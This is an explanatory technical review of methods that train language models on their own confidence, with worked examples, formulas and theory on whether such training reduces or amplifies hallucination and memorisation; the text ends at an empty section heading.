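# Whether training language models on their own confidence reduces or amplifies hallucination and memorisation

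## How a model is trained on its own confidence, and what is in dispute

Confidence-driven self-training is a family of methods for improving a language model without giving it correct answers to learn from. The model produces several responses to a training question. A program scores each response, either by the probability the model gave it or by how many of the other responses reach the same answer, then updates the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers proposed most of these methods in 2025, mainly for mathematics problems. The usual alternative there is a correctness reward, given to each response whose final answer matches a known one. Such training is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) avoid known answers mainly because they are expensive to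 obtain. They also cite future systems whose output people would find hard to evaluate.

A confidence reward is any reward computed from the model's own probabilities or from agreement among its own samples, so it includes no outside check on truth. It may still favour true responses if the model tends to give them more probability. It may also favour a false answer that the model keeps repeating, or text memorised during its original training.

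Suppose a model responds to the question "What is the capital of Tanzania?" eight times, with random sampling so that its responses differ. Each response sampled for training is called a rollout. Five rollouts name Dar es Salaam, the largest city and former capital, two correctly name Dodoma, and one is "I don't know". Suppose also that the model assigns these three responses probabilities of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.10, with the remaining 0.05 spread over others.

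| Response | Rollouts | Correctness reward | Majority-vote reward | Probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dar es Salaam | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Dodoma | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| "I don't know" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

The majority-vote method rewards only the five false responses. The probability method gives every response some reward, but it gives the most to the false answer and the least to the admission of ignorance. If the model had favoured Dodoma as strongly, both methods would have favoured the correct answer.

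### Scores of confidence

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At position t it computes a probability distribution pₜ over its whole vocabulary of V tokens, and a sampler draws the next token yₜ from that distribution. For a response y of T tokens, the simplest score is the response probability, the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn:

p(y) = ∏ₜ pₜ(yₜ)

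*Confidence Is All You Need* (Li, Skripkin and colleagues, 2025) introduces RLSC, a method that rewards a model for the probability it assigns to its own sampled responses. The method was derived from an analysis of what majority voting accomplishes. The chance that two independent samples match is Σ p(y)², summed over all possible responses. This sum is also the average probability of a sampled response, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when a single response has all the probability. Rewarding probability therefore pushes the model in the same direction as rewarding agreement between samples, without the need to count votes.

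Longer responses tend to have lower total probability, even when the model is confident in each token. A 300-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.95 has a total probability of about two in ten million. Averaging the log probabilities of the tokens, (1/T) Σₜ log pₜ(yₜ), removes most of this effect. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses this average in one version of its EM-RL method.

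Token entropy takes in the whole distribution at each position, including the tokens that the sampler did not draw:

Hₜ = −Σᵥ pₜ(v) log pₜ(v)

Low entropy means that a few tokens hold most of the probability. The other version of EM-RL uses the negative of this entropy, averaged over the response, as its reward. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the same reward in its method, RENT.

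Zhao and colleagues' method, Intuitor, uses self-certainty, the average distance of the model's distributions from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

self-certainty(y) = (1/T) Σₜ KL(U ‖ pₜ), where KL(U ‖ p) = −(1/V) Σᵥ log(V · p(v))

A vocabulary of four tokens is enough to show how entropy and self-certainty differ. The distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an entropy of 0.94 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms) and a self-certainty of 0.43. For (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01), the values are 0.17 and 2.08, so both scores rank the second distribution as more confident. At (0.997, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001), entropy is 0.02 and cannot fall below zero, while self-certainty is 3.80 and has no upper limit. Self-certainty gives every token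 in the vocabulary equal weight in its average, so making improbable tokens even less probable continues to increase the reward. Zhao and colleagues preferred self-certainty to entropy because earlier work had reported that it is less biased towards long responses.

*Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RLSF, which scores only the tokens of the final answer. It takes the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens at each position and averages these gaps. The gap is 0.60 for the first distribution above and 0.96 for the second. When the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.40 and 0.35, the gap is only 0.05, which shows a near tie that the top probability alone would not.

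Answer agreement measures confidence by how often a model's sampled answers match, without using token probabilities. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) draw 64 responses per question, extract the final answer from each, and treat the most common answer as if it were known to be correct. They then train on 32 of the 64, with a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. This is called "majority vote", although the most common answer wins even with less than half the votes. Agreement also needs answers that a program can extract and compare, and Prabhudesai and colleagues object that it cannot score long free-form responses.

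Semantic entropy extends agreement to free text by grouping responses that mean the same thing. Two responses belong to one group if each entails the other. With G rollouts, a group c has the share p(c) = |c|/G, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) log p(c), summed over the groups

In the Tanzania case the shares are 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125, and the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents EMPO, a method that rewards each rollout with its group's share of the rollouts. The paper acknowledges that a model could earn this reward by settling on confident but wrong answers, so EMPO skips questions whose semantic entropy is very low or very high. This filter limits training on questions that already have a near-unanimous answer. It cannot separate wrong answers from right ones, because when seven rollouts out of eight agree,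 the entropy is 0.38 nats whether their answer is right or wrong.

### From scores to weight updates

Most of these methods use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm that developers had already adopted for correctness rewards. For each question it samples a group of G rollouts and converts their rewards r₁ … r_G into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

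An update then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it in the others. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability further once it has moved by more than a set fraction from its value at sampling time, and a KL penalty discourages drift from a fixed reference model. Intuitor by default uses seven rollouts per problem and a small KL penalty, while EMPO uses no KL penalty. In the Tanzania case, a majority-vote reward gives the Dar es Salaam rollouts an advantage of +0.77 and all the others −1.29. A probability reward gives +0.76 to Dar es Salaam, −1.01 to Dodoma and −1.76 to "I don't know". A correctness reward would give +1.73 to Dodoma and −0.58 to everything else.

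Subtracting the group mean makes every score relative. If all eight rollouts are false but their confidence varies, at least one false rollout still scores above average, and training makes it more likely. When all eight rollouts give the same answer, a majority-vote reward is identical for all of them, so the advantages are zero and the question no longer contributes to training. A self-certainty reward, however, still varies between differently worded responses with the same answer, so training can keep raising confidence after the answer has stopped changing.

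Preference training turns scores into pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) takes a preferred response w and a rejected response l to the same question and minimises

−log σ(τ · g), with g = log[π(w)/π₀(w)] − log[π(l)/π₀(l)]

Here π is the probability under the model in training, π₀ the probability under a reference model, σ the logistic function and τ a positive constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. RLSF produces ten candidate responses per question by starting from each of the ten likeliest first tokens, ranks them by the probability gap, and makes pairs with the more confident response preferred. It can train on the pairs directly with DPO, or train a separate reward model on them and optimise against that with PPO, an older algorithm related to GRPO that uses a learned estimate of expected reward in place of the group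 mean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, apply DPO to votes, treating responses that match the most common answer as preferred and the rest as rejected. The eight Tanzania rollouts allow fifteen such pairs. Ten of them place the false answer above the true one, and five place it above the abstention. DPO pairs also don't record the size of the difference between responses, so a narrow lead counts as much as a wide one.

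RLSC uses the loss −(p_old(y) + α) log p(y), where p_old(y) is the probability of the sample y under the model that produced it, held fixed during training, and α is a small constant such as 0.1. p_old(y) matters for a short answer, but for a worked solution of several hundred tokens it is practically zero, so α supplies nearly all the weight. The loss is then close to that of ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own samples. Li and colleagues draw these samples at a low temperature, a setting that already favours likely tokens.

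| Method | What scores a rollout | How the score changes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitor | Self-certainty over the whole response | GRPO |
| EM-RL | Negative token entropy, or average log-probability | A simple policy gradient (REINFORCE) |
| RENT | Negative token entropy | GRPO |
| RLSC | Response probability | Its own weighted loss |
| RLSF | Gap between the two likeliest tokens in the answer | Preference pairs, then PPO or DPO |
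| TTRL | Match with the commonest answer | GRPO |
| EMPO | Share of rollouts with the same meaning | GRPO without the KL penalty, on questions of moderate entropy |

These methods remain in use. *DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) implements TTRL, Intuitor and an entropy reward in one training framework. It distinguishes methods that construct a temporary answer and grade outputs against it from methods that use the confidence score itself as the reward.

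### Falsehood, abstention and calibration

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A confident error is a false answer that the model gives high probability or repeats across samples; "Dar es Salaam" in the example is both. Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by saying "I don't know".

When a model sometimes abstains, its accuracy and hallucination rate no longer add up to one. The Tanzania rollouts contain two correct answers, five hallucinations and one abstention. If training turned the abstention into a sixth "Dar es Salaam", hallucinations would rise from five to six while accuracy stayed at two in eight. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would not show the change.

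A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence should be correct. Researchers use a few statistics to measure calibration and a model's related ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into groups of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random correct answer gets higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The Brier score is the average of (c − o)², where c is the confidence in an answer and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score,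 while higher values are better for AUROC.

The three can disagree. Take 200 invented answers, of which 130 are correct, and three ways of attaching confidence to them:

| Confidence attached | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to one half (70% correct), 0.6 to the other half (60% correct) | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.245 |
| 0.65 to every answer | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.228 |
| 0.99 to every answer | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.343 |

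A model that reports 0.65 confidence for every answer has a perfect ECE if 65% of its answers are correct, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to trust. The last row shows what happens if a confidence reward pushes every answer towards certainty while accuracy stays the same. The model stays calibrated under such training only if its accuracy rises along with its confidence.

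ECE and the Brier score also need a confidence between 0 and 1, such as an answer's probability, the share of samples that agree with it, or a percentage stated in words. A self-certainty of 2.08 is outside that range, but self-certainty can still rank answers, so it can be used to compute an AUROC. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that entropy and average log-probability are not probabilities of being correct unless someone first calibrates them against known answers.

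### Three kinds of memorised content

A model memorises specific training content when it stores that content and can later reproduce it. The word "memorisation" covers three things here, which need different tests and cause different harms.

Benchmark answers are the most familiar example of memorised material. Public test questions, often with their solutions, end up in the web text on which developers first train a model, a problem known as contamination. A confidence reward could then raise test scores by strengthening recall of stored answers without improving the model's reasoning. This concern is stronger because several of the experiments train and test on the same questions. Zuo and colleagues apply TTRL to each benchmark separately and then test on that benchmark. Prabhudesai and colleagues also train and test on the same questions, except on one benchmark that has a standard training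 split. Neither group uses correct answers in this training, so the model must have already learned any answer it recalls.

Models can also memorise text and private data from pretraining, such as passages of books, licensed code, and names with telephone numbers. Getting a model to output this content is called extraction. The harm is disclosure or copying, even when the output is accurate. Mathematics benchmarks would not show whether extraction had increased or decreased.

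Lastly, a model can memorise its own false statements, even if no document contained them, because rollouts become training content once an update uses them. The wrong answer "Dar es Salaam" may come up five times in eight at first and, after enough rounds, every time.

A model can hallucinate less without memorising less. Memorised benchmark answers are usually true, so a model that recites more of them will make fewer errors on the benchmark.

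### Entropy minimisation and pseudo-labels

The idea of training a model on its own confidence is about twenty years older than its use on language models. In 2004 Grandvalet and Bengio proposed training classifiers to minimise the entropy of their predictions on unlabelled data. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trace today's confidence rewards to that work and to Lee's pseudo-labels of 2013, which treat a classifier's confident guesses as true labels. The reasoning was that examples of one class tend to form dense clusters, so a good boundary between classes should run through sparsely populated regions. *Decoupled Entropy Minimization* (2025) explains how lowering entropy moves the boundary into those regions. Later work applied the same objective at test time to adapt image classifiers to new kinds of image.

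A known hazard of training a classifier on its own guesses is that a wrong guess becomes a training target, which the classifier then repeats with more confidence. Yet the benefit in image classification does not seem to come only from reinforcing correct guesses. *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) reports that adapting a classifier only on images it had initially got wrong still helped. How far this carries over to facts is uncertain. Thousands of similar images of the same class can pull a misread photograph to the right side of a decision boundary, but a question about Tanzania's capital has no cluster of similar questions with the same answer.

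Reinforcement learning has traditionally rewarded high entropy to keep a system exploring, and *Entropy Regularization* (2026) notes that entropy penalties have almost always worked in that direction. Confidence rewards instead encourage low entropy.

### The dispute

Advocates of training models on their own confidence start from an observed correlation between confidence and correctness. Zhao and colleagues argue that language models are less confident on unfamiliar tasks and that higher confidence often accompanies correct answers, so training a model to be more confident should also make it more accurate. Prabhudesai and colleagues concede that confidence doesn't guarantee correctness, but point out that it is often the only signal available without feedback. If advocates are right, rewarding confidence should also remove hallucinations, at least those that are low-probability guesses.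 For example, a model that gives Dodoma 60% and Dar es Salaam 25% when asked for Tanzania's capital would learn to stop naming Dar es Salaam.

Critics say the same loop can reinforce errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a false but popular answer can win the vote, earn the reward, and take a larger share of the vote in the next round. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the most common answer can reflect a systematic error, especially on hard problems, and that the vote discards whatever the minority responses got right. Wang and colleagues distinguish errors due to a small sample, which shrink quickly as rollouts are added, from errors due to the model's underlying preference, which do not shrink. Without outside supervision, a decisive majority looks equally reliable whether its answer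 is right or wrong.

The two sides agree in part. He et al. conclude that all rewards of this kind sharpen the distribution a model started with, which succeeds where initial confidence matches correctness and fails badly where it does not. The outcome therefore depends largely on how often a model's preferred answer is true, which may differ from one subject to another. Mathematics may be a favourable case, since faulty calculations can go wrong in many different ways while sound ones converge on the same answer. By contrast, a widespread misconception about a capital city leads most samples to the same wrong answer.

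When a model is rewarded for matching the most common response among its own samples, "I don't know" earns the reward only if the model already says it most often. Otherwise, the reward favours the most common answer, even if few samples agree on it. When "I don't know" is the most common response, the reward also suppresses any correct answers the model occasionally gives. The reward ignores how much harm a false answer would do.

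Critics also point to memorisation. A model is highly confident when predicting text it has memorised, so a reward based on token probabilities could favour reciting that text over composing something new, whether the text is a benchmark solution, somebody's address or a common falsehood. The counter-argument is that an update can only reinforce what appears in the rollouts, and responses to mathematics problems seldom contain personal addresses.

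## What theory predicts when confidence is rewarded

For majority-vote rewards, the claim that confidence training sharpens a model's initial distribution is a theorem, which He and colleagues prove from the usual objective of reinforcement learning on language models:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y to question x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a reference model, and the positive constant β sets the cost of moving away from the reference. The distribution that maximises this objective has a known form:

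π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. A majority-vote reward is either 1 or 0, so the exponential equals e^(1/β) for responses with the commonest answer and 1 for all others. If p is the commonest answer's share of the probability, its new share p* satisfies

p*/(1 − p*) = e^(1/β) · p/(1 − p)

A full update multiplies the odds of the most common answer by e^(1/β). The probabilities of all other answers shrink by the same factor, whether they are true, false or admissions of ignorance.

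In the question about Tanzania's capital, the model gives Dar es Salaam a probability of 0.60, or odds of 1.5. With β = 1, the update multiplies those odds by 2.72 to give 4.08, which raises the probability to 0.80. If the updated model becomes the reference for each new round and Dar es Salaam keeps winning, its probability rises to 0.92 in the second round and 0.97 in the third. Over the three rounds, the probability of the correct answer, Dodoma, falls from 0.25 to 0.02.

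This result depends on replacing the reference after each round. If the original model remained the reference, the optimum would stay at 0.80 however long training went on. Even a permanent reference gives little protection when β is small, though. At β = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of about 22,000. He and colleagues' default training runs had no KL term, which corresponds to β = 0. The optimum is then complete certainty from the first round, and only the small gradient steps delay reaching it.

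### What the proof needs

The theorem as stated assumes that the most common answer never changes and that its share rises with every update. It concludes that the share approaches 1 geometrically, with the remaining gap shrinking by a factor of e^(−1/β) per round. But a share can rise with every update without approaching 1, as in the sequence 0.60, 0.65, 0.675, 0.6875 and so on, which never passes 0.70.

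The proof in the paper's appendix derives the geometric rate from a stronger condition, that every update covers at least a fixed fraction η of the distance to that round's optimum. Near certainty, each update multiplies the gap by 1 − η(1 − e^(−1/β)), which at β = 1 is 0.37 for full updates and 0.94 for updates that cover a tenth of the distance. The stated rate of e^(−1/β) therefore holds only for full updates.

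One inequality in the proof also assumes too early that the gap shrinks as fast as it does near certainty. In the Tanzania example, the gap shrinks to 0.49 times its size in the first round, not 0.37. Using the rate at the starting share as the bound fixes this step, because the gap shrinks faster in later rounds. The conclusion still holds, and it agrees with a check on four mathematics problems, each trained with 1,024 rollouts. The most common answer began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps.

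The assumption of a stable majority is weakest when two answers start close together. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, derive the probability that the runner-up wins. If each answer has its own adjustable score, this is the probability that normally distributed noise exceeds the initial gap between the two scores. The noise comes from the votes of the first few sampled groups, and its standard deviation grows with the square root of the step size. In one simulation with ten options and two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the runs. After this early phase, the lead becomes very hard to reverse. On a question the model can barely decide, chance may therefore determine which answer it ends up repeating, and a correct answer that starts in second place can still win.

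He and colleagues offer only a proof sketch for other confidence rewards. It relies on a property they call reward-confidence monotonicity, meaning that a more probable response always earns a higher reward. Response probability has this property, but they acknowledge that self-certainty does not and needs a separate analysis. Average log-probability can also violate it when responses differ in length. For example, a one-token answer with probability 0.5 has an average log-probability of −0.69. A three-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.7 is less probable overall, at 0.34, but scores higher, at −0.36. All these rewards plausibly push a model towards certainty, but the theorem does not establish which response the model will end on under each one.

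### A known fact, an unknown fact and a misconception

Whether sharpening reduces false answers depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a model is asked three questions. It has learned the answer to the first fairly well. It hasn't learned the answer to the second, so its guesses are spread over many answers. On the third, it has learned a common misconception.

| Question | Most probable answer | Probability of the right answer | Error before | Error after full sharpening |
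|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | Right, 0.70 | 0.70 | 30% | 0% |
| Unknown fact | Wrong, 0.20 | 0.10 | 90% | 100% |
| Misconception | Wrong, 0.80 | 0.15 | 85% | 100% |
| Average | 0.57 | 0.32 | 68.3% | 66.7% |

Full sharpening lowers the error rate of sampled answers by less than two percentage points. It raises the mean confidence in the top answer from 0.57 to 1.0, although one top answer in three is right both before and after sharpening. A user who always took the model's most probable answer would see no change in accuracy, but would lose a useful warning, because the model's confidence on the unknown fact rises from 0.20 to 1.0.

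The gain is small because two effects partly cancel. Where the top answer is right, sharpening removes sampling errors, which raises the probability of a correct answer by 0.30 on the known fact. Where the top answer is wrong, sharpening removes the occasional correct response, which lowers that probability by 0.10 on the unknown fact and 0.15 on the misconception. If the model had started at 0.90 on the known fact, the gain there would have been only 0.10, and average error would have risen from 61.7% to 66.7%. A model that already answers reliably where its top answer is right therefore has little to gain from sharpening and can still lose correct responses elsewhere.

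Error can also fall and then rise during training. With full updates at β = 1, the average error in the example goes from 68.3% to 66.6%, 66.2% and 66.4%, and settles at 66.7%. Stopping after the second round would be slightly better than training to the end, even though every vote goes the same way in each round. The effect is far too small to explain the collapses seen in experiments, but it shows that accuracy can rise and then fall without any change in the model's preferences.

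Now change only the unknown fact, so that "I don't know" is its commonest response, at 0.30, with the top wrong answer still at 0.20 and the right one at 0.10. The other wrong answers share the remaining 0.40. The reward rule is the same, but it now produces abstention:

| Average over the three questions | Correct | False | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 58.3% | 10.0% |
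| After full sharpening | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

False answers fall by 25 percentage points while accuracy hardly changes. Abstention only has to be more common than the most common wrong answer, not all wrong answers combined, so a modest rate of abstention could be enough when guesses are scattered. On the misconception, that rate would have to exceed 0.80.

### When sharpening is an improvement

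A model cannot gain information about the world from its own output. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, proposed that training on that output can still help for a computational reason. Calculating the probability of a given response is easy, but finding the most probable response to a question is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method does it efficiently for every model. When that response is good but ordinary sampling rarely produces it, the model has "hidden knowledge", and sharpening makes the response easy to sample.

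Huang and colleagues call a model sharpened, with tolerances ε and δ, if it gives at least 1 − δ of its probability to the original model's most probable response on all but a fraction ε of questions. The definition doesn't require that response to be correct, so the fully sharpened model in the three-question example meets it perfectly while getting two answers wrong. Their framework tacitly assumes, as they acknowledge, that the most probable response is useful. Their experiments give this assumption some support on reasoning tasks, where choosing the most probable of 50 sampled responses often beat greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at each step.

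The same theory suggests that rewarding confidence can improve short factual answers less than long solutions. If one response has more than half the probability, greedy decoding always finds it. In the example, greedy decoding would already return both the known fact and the misconception. But when a mathematical solution runs to several hundred tokens, the best response may have a tiny probability, and greedy decoding can miss it.

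To measure how hard it is to find such a response by sampling, Huang and colleagues use the average of 1/π(y*), where π(y*) is the original model's probability for its most probable response. For the three short questions this average is 2.6. For a 300-token solution whose tokens each have probability 0.95, it is about five million. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples any method of this type needs must grow in proportion to this average. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unlikely responses can sometimes avoid this requirement, and accepting a response almost as probable as y* also reduces the number of samples needed.

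When the reward is the log-probability of the whole response under the original model, the optimal policy is proportional to π_base^(1 + 1/β). At β = 1, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the Tanzania example, Dar es Salaam rises from 0.60 to 0.83, compared with 0.80 under the majority vote, and "I don't know" falls from 0.10 to 0.02, compared with 0.05 under the vote. Rewarding log-probability therefore penalises an uncommon abstention more heavily than an uncommon answer, whereas the vote treats all minority responses alike.

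Sharpening on whole responses can also favour a different answer from sharpening on final answers. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through 60 differently worded solutions, each with probability 0.01, and a wrong answer through one stock solution with probability 0.05. A vote over final answers favours the right answer by 0.60 to 0.05, but full sharpening on response probability favours the stock solution, because it is the most probable single response. If that solution is memorised text, rewarding response probability promotes recitation. Voting partly avoids this risk because it treats memorised and freshly composed solutions with the same answer equally.

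### Why more samples do not repair a wrong majority

Drawing more rollouts looks like an obvious safeguard against bad votes. Wang and colleagues show exactly what it can achieve, in a simplified case with two possible answers and an odd number m of rollouts. Let ρ be the probability that one rollout is correct. Set B to 1 if the model's underlying majority is wrong (ρ below one half) and to 0 if it is right. Let V be the probability that the sampled majority differs from the underlying one. The probability U of a wrong vote is then

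U = B + (1 − 2B) · V

When the underlying majority is right, the vote is wrong only if sampling variation changes the result, so U equals V. When the underlying majority is wrong, the vote is right only if sampling variation changes the result, so U equals 1 − V. V shrinks at least as fast as exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²) as the number of rollouts m grows. More rollouts therefore make the vote more likely to match the underlying majority, even when that majority is wrong.

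If ρ is 0.4, a single rollout is wrong 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine rollouts is wrong 73% of the time, and a majority vote of 65 is wrong about 95% of the time. At ρ = 0.6, a majority vote of 65 is wrong only about 5% of the time.

The formula requires a question with only two possible answers, so that a vote that doesn't pick the wrong answer must pick the right one. On an open question, the vote may pick a different wrong answer instead. In both cases, with enough rollouts, the vote settles on the model's most probable answer, which is wrong for two of the three questions in the example.

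Wang and colleagues also bound the error of a model trained on preference pairs made from such votes. The bound includes the fraction of questions whose underlying majority answer is wrong, and adding rollouts or training pairs doesn't reduce that fraction. Because it is an upper bound, it doesn't prove that the trained model will make that many errors. It is also specific to the model that produced the votes at one update. Training changes that model, and an update on one question can change its answers to others.

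### How questions influence one another

The sharpening theorem treats each question separately. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, models what happens when many questions share parameters, to explain why He and colleagues saw stable training on 128 problems or fewer and collapse on 512 or more. Each of N problems has two possible answers, + and −. Problem i has log-odds zᵢ in favour of +, made up of a parameter of its own and a contribution from a parameter v that all problems share:

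zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

The constant λ is the strength of the coupling. In a real model, v could be anything that moves many answers in the same direction, such as a preference for a certain format or number.

With three rollouts per problem, the average push from a majority-vote reward is F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1), where p is the probability of +. It is zero at p = 0.5, points towards whichever answer leads, and fades as the model becomes certain. When training draws problems at random with step size η, the log-odds change at the rate

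dzᵢ/dt = (η/N) · F(zᵢ) + ηλ² · ⟨F⟩

where ⟨F⟩ is the average push over all problems. The first term sharpens each problem towards its own majority, and it weakens as N grows because each problem receives a smaller part of the training. The shared term does not weaken with N, since every problem contributes to it.

If half the problems lean towards + and half towards −, the shared pushes cancel. Random noise upsets the balance slightly, and the model amplifies the disturbance as long as its answers are undecided, with p roughly between 0.21 and 0.79. Sharpening eventually takes the problems out of this range, but with more problems it takes longer. Beyond a critical number, the shared drift wins and all problems end on the same answer. Ding's formula for this number is

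N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(a)])

where δ is the size of the initial disturbance, a is the size of the log-odds at the start, and F* is the largest value of F.

In Ding's simulations, collapse began when λ² · N · ln[F*/F(a)] reached about 2.6. With λ = 0.1 and initial probabilities of 0.62 for the favoured answers, that threshold is about 500 problems. It rises to about 4,500 with initial probabilities of 0.73, and above 0.79 the simplified model never collapses. Nobody has measured λ for a large language model, so these figures show how the threshold varies but can't establish its value in practice.

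This failure is worse than anything in the three-question example because it can also eliminate right answers that started with a clear majority. Initial confidence prevents it even when that confidence is in wrong answers, so a model with firm misconceptions would avoid collective collapse but keep its misconceptions. If the response that spreads is "I don't know", the same mechanism might make the model decline questions it could answer, although Ding did not test this.

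In a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, Ding prevented collapse by removing the shared direction and brought it back by restoring that direction. Predictions calculated from the network's initial state ranked individual runs by risk, but they were correct no more often than always predicting collapse. A bonus for variety across each batch's answers stopped the drift towards one common answer, but another collective failure replaced it and accuracy still fell.

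Coupling can also change which answer wins on a single question. Hwang and colleagues show that when the two leading answers are close, training against the remaining answers can lower the probability of whichever of the two shares more parameters with them. The initial leader may then lose for reasons unrelated to its truth or its initial share. In tests on multiple-choice questions with three models, their calculations from before training predicted the winners better than a statistical model fitted to the outcomes.

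### What calibration implies for rare facts

The theories so far take a model's initial errors as given. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, explain why some of those errors exist even if the original training data contain no falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what somebody ate for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can infer from other facts. Their bound has the form

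hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − small terms

The monofact rate is the fraction of training examples whose fact appears exactly once. It estimates how often a new example would state a fact absent from the training data, just as many species seen only once in a survey suggest that others remain unseen. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to statements absent from its training data. It cannot tell which of these are true, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods. If the monofact rate for some kind of fact is one half, about half of a calibrated model's statements of that kind will be false.

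The bound assumes that no unseen statement is much more likely to be true than the others, and its small terms are small only when falsehoods greatly outnumber facts and the training set is large. It gives no reason to expect errors on frequently repeated facts, which a model can learn from repetition, or on arithmetic, which it can learn from rules. *Innovation* (2026) points out that, under weaker assumptions, the bound becomes uninformative once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements. *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025) tested the relationship empirically and found that its coefficients varied considerably with the model and the data, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of effects than exact rates.

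A model is "calibrated" here if statements it produces with a given probability occur, on average, with that probability in the language it learned from. This differs from the meaning behind expected calibration error. A confidence reward breaks this match by concentrating probability on a few responses, which loosens the lower bound on the rate of false statements. With a monofact rate of 0.20 and miscalibration of 0.02, at least 18% of statements must be false, ignoring the small terms. If miscalibration rises to 0.60, the bound is negative and therefore allows any rate of false statements.

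A model that is badly calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense could always abstain, state only well-known facts, or repeat a single falsehood. They note that training after pretraining tends to reduce hallucination but worsen calibration, and give GPT-4 as an example. GPT-4 was trained partly on human feedback, so its reward could include information about truth. When a reward contains no such information, losing calibration makes a lower hallucination rate possible but does not train the model to achieve it.

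### Why grading can reward a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the bound to questions with prompts and to models that can say "I don't know". It links writing true statements to telling valid statements from errors, using a test that counts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a threshold. The model's error rate is then at least about twice the test's error rate, minus a term for miscalibration and another for the ratio of valid to false responses.

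This argument applies to confidence rewards, which also use the model's own probability to score its output. In Kalai and colleagues' model of arbitrary facts, a person whom the training data never mention is equally likely to have been born on any of 365 dates, whatever probabilities the language model gives them. Its chance of naming the right date is therefore 1 in 365 both before and after sharpening. Training replaces varied guesses with one date repeated with full confidence. No other confidence score could do better, because none contains information about that birthday.

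A model could avoid the error by abstaining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that current grading discourages this. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 1% chance of being right is worth 0.01 points on average and an abstention is worth nothing. Guessing is therefore the best policy however little the model knows. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A majority-vote reward, by contrast, credits abstention when it is already the most common response. Kalai and colleagues also argue that hallucination is not inevitable, since a system could answer from a fixed database and abstain on everything else. Only calibrated base models, those with no training after pretraining, must make such errors.

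Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state a confidence target t and deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error (9 points at t = 0.9), with no penalty for abstaining. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds t. A confidence reward cannot apply this penalty, because that requires knowing which answers are wrong.

A model could instead use its own confidence to decide when to abstain, if it does so before sharpening. With a threshold of 0.5, the original model in the three-question example would answer the known fact correctly, abstain on the unknown one and get the misconception wrong. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would score 0 in total. After full sharpening, every confidence is 1.0, so the model would never abstain. It would get one question right and two wrong, for a total score of −1.

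## How well confidence separates true answers from false ones

An abstention rule of this kind works only if a model tends to be less confident when it is wrong. Confidence rewards depend on the same tendency, which researchers can measure in existing models without further training. Across a whole test, confidence usually gives some indication of whether an answer is true, but a much weaker one among the answers a model is most confident about. Instruction-tuned models give more of these high-confidence answers and get a larger share of them wrong.

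### Evidence in favour of the signal

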